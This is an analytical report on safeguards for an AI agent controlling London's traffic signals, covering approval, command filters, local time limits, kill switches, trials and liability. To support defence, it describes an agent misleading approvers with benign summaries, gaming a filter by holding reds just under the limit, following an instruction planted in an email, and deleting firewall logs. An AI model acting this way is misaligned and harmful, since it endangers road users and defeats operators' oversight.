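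Human approval works best for decisions that are rare, important and not very urgent. If an agent proposed 50 incident responses a day, checking them at five minutes each would take one person just over four hours a day. If it proposed a change at each of London's 4,300 optimised signals every five minutes, staff would receive 51,600 proposals an hour. Checking those at 30 seconds each would take 430 people working without a break.

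Approval can also be too slow even when there are few proposals. In Wei and Yang's simulation, the best first-time result with a language model cut an ambulance's delay by about 92 seconds. A person who took 90 seconds to approve the change would use up almost all of that benefit.

Staff's habit of approving proposals is harder to deal with than speed. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous. At 50 proposals a day, staff see a dangerous one about every 20 days, after approving nearly a thousand good ones. If they catch 90 per cent of the dangerous proposals, one gets through about every 200 days. If their attention slips and they catch only half, one gets through about every 40 days.

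An authority could measure how well staff catch dangerous proposals from the software by adding a deliberately bad one each day and recording whether anyone rejects it. Separate software would discard any of these test proposals that staff approved by mistake. Automatic warnings are less likely to help. If one proposal in a thousand were dangerous, and a checking program flagged every dangerous proposal but also 1 per cent of the good ones, about ten of every eleven warnings would be false, and staff might learn to ignore them.

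Staff also need an accurate summary of what they are approving. If the agent writes the summary, it might describe a plan as "temporary traffic management" when the commands would stop traffic at 47 junctions for ten minutes. A separate program should produce the summary from the commands.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. An authority should also make proposals expire if no one answers them. Otherwise, a tired operator might treat a deadline as permission, as one of OpenAI's agents did.

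### Setting timings within limits

The SCOOT traffic control system has adjusted signal timings for decades without a person approving every change, and an agent could reasonably do the same if its account permits nothing else. Engineers should test this by logging in as the agent and trying to command a signal stage, because OpenAI and the firm that tested Claude were both wrong about what their agents could reach.

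Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen login is useful. If someone steals a credential at a random moment, one that expires after 15 minutes works for another seven and a half minutes on average, while a password that changes once a year works for about six months. The central system should also check the agent's permission at every request. These measures don't stop an intruder who remains inside the agent's computer, because the intruder receives each new credential when the agent does.

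Engineers should limit how far the agent can move each timing from their own plan. Suppose the plan gives a side road 20 seconds of green and the agent may change this by up to four seconds. If the limit is measured from the previous timing, three successive cuts can reduce the green to eight seconds. If it is measured from the plan, the green never falls below 16 seconds.

The agent could cut a side road's green time by a fifth, from 20 seconds to 16, without anyone noticing. To detect this, the authority could run the agent and SCOOT in alternate weeks at the same junctions and compare journey times on every approach, including the quiet ones. CISA and its partners recommend setting in advance a performance threshold below which control returns to the non-AI system.

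### Commanding stages through a command filter

An agent that can request any stage at any junction needs a command filter, a simple, separate program that checks each command against fixed rules before the command reaches the equipment. The filter doesn't take the agent's reasons as input, so a planted instruction can't cause it to make an exception.

Suppose the filter lets the agent put at most 1 per cent of London's 6,400 sites, or 64, into an unusual state every five minutes. A site counts as unusual once any vehicle approach has been red for three minutes. Stopping the whole city would then take 100 periods of five minutes:

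(6,400 ÷ 64) × 5 = 500 minutes

| Time since the attack began | Sites affected | Share of all sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 64 | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 384 | 6% |
| 1 hour | 768 | 12% |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 6,400 | 100% |

The central system reaches only about 5,500 sites, and the agent would need about 430 minutes to stop them all. If staff noticed the problem and disconnected the agent within half an hour, they would have a few hundred stopped sites to deal with instead of several thousand.

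To enforce this limit, the filter needs its own clock for every approach, because blocking commands isn't enough. If the agent requests a pedestrian stage and then sends nothing else, traffic stays on red and the filter has no command to block. When the allowance has run out and another site is nearing three minutes of red, the filter has to take that site away from the agent and return it to SCOOT or a fall-back mode.

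An agent could also do serious harm without breaking the rule. It could repeatedly hold an approach at red for just under three minutes and then give it seven seconds of green. The approach would have a green light about 4 per cent of the time, and no site would ever count as unusual. Another rule could require every approach to receive at least half its planned green time in every 15-minute period.

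Location matters as well, because 64 stopped sites around the Thames bridges would cause far more disruption than 64 scattered across the suburbs. The filter could have lower limits for individual districts and for the roads around hospitals. But every added rule makes the filter harder to test, and if nobody fully understands it, it would lose much of its advantage over the agent.

The filter's position in the network determines which attacks it can stop. If it sits between the agent and the central system, it cannot stop an intruder who takes over the central system. Placing it between the central system and the cabinets would protect against both the agent and such an intruder, but London's platform runs on hosted servers, so TfL would need the supplier's cooperation. The filter should also have its own computer, accounts and administrators.

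The filter could also fail without anyone noticing, as SCOPE's safety check did in Gao and Liu's tests. Each day, an authority could send the filter a forbidden command addressed to a test controller and suspend the agent if the command got through.

### Emergency exceptions and their price

Some real emergencies require unusual settings at more than 64 sites. If police had to stop traffic at 150 junctions to evacuate an area, the filter would allow 64 immediately, another 64 after five minutes and the last 22 after ten, and people could die during the delay.

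The authority needs to approve exceptions in advance. Each could be a named plan with a fixed list of junctions, a fixed signal stage for each junction and an automatic end time. Police and traffic engineers could agree these plans and test them in simulation.

Anyone who wanted to bring the city to a standstill would then try to trigger an exception. If the largest plan covered 400 sites, an intruder who activated it could affect all of them at once, which would take about 31 minutes under the ordinary allowance. An attacker might not need to break in, because a convincing false bomb report could persuade staff to activate the plan.

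Exceptions should be as narrow as emergency planners can accept, and the agent should be able to suggest one but not activate it. Two people could call the police back on a known number and then activate the exception with credentials that the agent never handles. The call might take a minute or two, which is probably acceptable for an evacuation but too slow for an ambulance. Ambulances would need a narrower exception that automatically turns a few lights green along one route for a short time.

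### Limits that work without the central system

A time limit in each cabinet would still work if an intruder took over the agent, the filter and the central system. For example, once any vehicle approach has been red for ten minutes, the controller could ignore central requests for an hour and use its own detectors. The rule needs only a clock, so false queue data can't disable it. Giving a quiet side road an unneeded seven-second green every ten minutes, plus a five-second intergreen, would take about 2 per cent of the junction's time.

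Together, the two limits prevent an attacker from holding more than 128 sites at once, or 2 per cent of the total. A site becomes unusual after three minutes and the cabinet ends the red after ten, so each site stays unusual for at most seven minutes, and only two of the filter's groups of 64 can overlap in that time. If the filter failed completely, the attacker could stop every connected site that has a suitable stage, but only for ten minutes.

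The rule would need exceptions at places such as Tower Bridge, where the red has to last as long as the bridge is raised. If engineers added the rule during the 1,300 signal reviews TfL does each year, reaching 5,500 sites would take more than four years. An agent that commands stages should therefore start only at junctions where the rule is already installed.

Staff also need manual switches that the agent can't alter. One should cut off the agent and leave SCOOT running, and another should cut off the central system and put every controller into its fall-back mode. Cutting the agent's link physically, or with network equipment that it has no account on, is safer than sending it a message to stop. It would be safer still to make the agent's access expire unless the control room renews it every minute.

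After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended ways to interrupt or halt an agent. Making sure that someone uses them is harder. A shift supervisor who needs a director's permission to stop the agent may spend the most critical half-hour waiting.

A rough calculation suggests that supervisors should disconnect a suspect agent early. Suppose the agent saved London £550 million a year compared with SCOOT, the top of the earlier range for Fusion. Disconnecting it by mistake would then cost about £63,000 an hour on average. If a day of all-red cost an extra £96 million, as in the earlier example, a one-hour disconnection that prevented it would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were only one in 1,500. Disconnecting the central system would cost more because SCOOT would stop too, so supervisors would need stronger evidence before doing it.

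### Changing the configuration

An agent has little reason to change the configuration directly. These changes are rarely urgent, and they could remove the protections that limit everything else the agent does. It could still save engineers time by drafting a new stage or finding an intergreen that looks too short.

Separate software could check the draft configuration against the junction's list of conflicts, and an engineer could then sign it and activate it at the roadside. Activating each cabinet on site would also slow the spread of a harmful configuration. At the pace of the earlier recovery estimate, it would take 55 hours to reach 5,500 cabinets, whereas with remote activation it could reach them all within minutes.

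An engineer who has signed hundreds of good drafts may still miss an omitted conflict, for the same reason that control-room staff miss a bad proposal. The authority should install each change at one junction first, check the lights shown on the street, and keep the old version ready to restore.

### From a few junctions to the whole city

CISA and its partners recommend testing first on separate equipment, then on realistic systems that include physical controllers, and only then in live operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise increasing an agent's access and independence in stages and reducing them after failures.

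A small trial can miss faults that would occur daily across a whole city. If an agent controls ten junctions for 30 days without a serious fault, the true rate could still be as high as about one fault per 100 junction-days, at 95 per cent confidence. Across 5,500 junctions, that would mean 55 serious faults a day. Showing at the same confidence that the city would have fewer than one a day requires about 16,500 junction-days without a fault, such as 55 junctions for 300 days.

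This calculation assumes that faults occur independently, so however long the trial lasts, it doesn't cover a planted instruction or a bad update that affects every junction at once. The command filter and the local time limits have to deal with those. Trial results also apply only to the version tested, so a new model should start at a lower level of authority until it has passed its own trial.

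### Logs and drills

Logs should record what the agent read, what it proposed, which commands the filter allowed and what the lights actually did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs a security update and then deletes the firewall logs because someone asked for both in the same instruction. The agent should therefore have no permission to alter its logs. It should also appear in them under its own identity, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

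A log can be useless if it is too long to read or if the agent's account of its reasons is false. Checking the agent's commands against the controllers' reports and camera images is more reliable than asking the agent what it did.

Drills would show whether staff can manage without the central system. TfL could warn the emergency services, disconnect one district early on a Sunday morning, and record how long it takes to reach the supplier, how many signal controllers enter the right fall-back mode, and which ones need a site visit. Montgomery County's experience suggests that out-of-date settings would be a common problem.

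CISA and its partners warn that people who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Staff could practise by working a few shifts each year without the agent, though traffic would probably flow a little worse during those shifts. A practice shift on a quiet Sunday can't reproduce gridlock or an intruder who is still inside the network, so managers would need to use simulations to rehearse the decisions those situations require.

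### Where advocates of automation would object

Supporters of automation could argue that this plan accounts for the harm software might do but not the harm bad timings already do. If better control saves London £200 million a year, a one-year delay for trials costs more than twice the £96 million assumed for an all-red day, which would make extreme caution too expensive.

This is a good argument for software that sets timings within limits, and such software doesn't need human approval for each small change. The argument is weaker for an agent that commands stages, because the savings estimate comes from TfL's forecast for Fusion, which only sets timings. Nobody has measured how much more London would gain from direct control of stages. The £96 million figure also doesn't include any value for deaths.

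The filter's limit should rarely hinder the agent, even in the unusual events that advocates could cite to justify having one. A burst water main may require long reds on several roads, but it is unlikely to affect 64 sites within five minutes. If trials showed that staff often needed a higher limit, they could raise it using evidence from real incidents.

A third complaint is that safeguards add complexity. Every filter, account and logging system contains software that can fail or give an intruder another way in, and CISA and its partners count added complexity among the risks of AI. For many junctions, this is a good reason to keep the agent in an advisory role. An advisory system needs no filter, and Boston's experience with Green Light shows that advice alone can reduce delay.

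### The law in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it to be a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed both the definition of a safety component and the date these requirements start to apply.

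Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers people or property. The regulation's introduction excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation, so a supplier could argue that software meant to reduce delay falls outside the high-risk rules. But an agent that can trap ambulances might well qualify under the second test, and regulators or courts may have to decide.

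The high-risk duties for road traffic begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* confirms that the later date covers systems used in critical infrastructure. If a supplier has already put the same type and model on the market by then, a grace period applies until the design changes significantly. These rules do not directly govern a system used only in London, but a supplier that sold the same product in the EU would have to follow them there.

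*The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* is Britain's main law on the security of essential services. Its duties for operators of these services apply automatically to an organisation that relies on network and information systems to provide a listed service and exceeds the threshold for that service. For road authorities, the threshold is 50 billion vehicle miles a year, according to the text reproduced by the compliance company Prighter.

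London probably falls below the threshold of fifty billion miles. Reaching it would take about 5,600 miles for each of the city's roughly nine million residents, which is a lot for a place where many people don't drive. As originally made in 2018, the regulations also let the responsible authority designate an organisation below the threshold. Whether this has happened for London's traffic signals is unclear, so the law's duties for protecting essential services may not apply to them.

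The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the House of Lords would consider it again on 7 December. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, even if it had not yet disrupted a service, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The government has also proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI-related incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

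Managed service providers and data centre operators would also have to warn customers probably harmed by an incident. But that duty would begin only after the full report, which could come three days after the provider discovered the problem, so TfL would need a contract that requires a warning within minutes. The new duties may also take some time to apply. MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026) reports that the government plans to phase them in and consult on technical thresholds.

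### Who answers for the agent?

Suppose an instruction planted in an email leads an agent to request all-red signals across London. Transport for London (TfL), the platform's supplier and the model's developer could each plausibly blame the other two. TfL had connected the agent to the mailbox and let it control signal stages, the developer's model followed a stranger's instruction, and the supplier's platform accepted thousands of similar requests without checking them.

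TfL would have to answer to the public first, because it runs the signals and chose how much authority to give the agent. It might recover some of its costs from the supplier, depending on their contract. Recovering costs from the model's developer could be harder, because the developer may have a contract only with the supplier. CISA and its partners advise defining each party's role in advance to avoid disputes about liability, and they hold humans ultimately responsible for physical safety, but neither government guide specifies who pays.

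A sensible contract would make each organisation responsible for what it can control and require it to keep evidence.

| Organisation | What it should answer for | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| TfL | The agent's authority, emergency exceptions and the decision to disconnect | Tested permissions, approval records and drill results |
| Supplier | The platform, the command filter and software updates | Daily filter tests, access logs and records of changes |
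| Model developer | The model's known weaknesses and changes to its behaviour | Test results, incident reports and notices of new versions |

CISA and its partners recommend that AI vendors disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that operators control when AI features are switched off. TfL should also have the right to refuse a new model version. If the developer withdrew the old version, TfL could go back to using the agent only to advise staff until the new version had passed the same trials.
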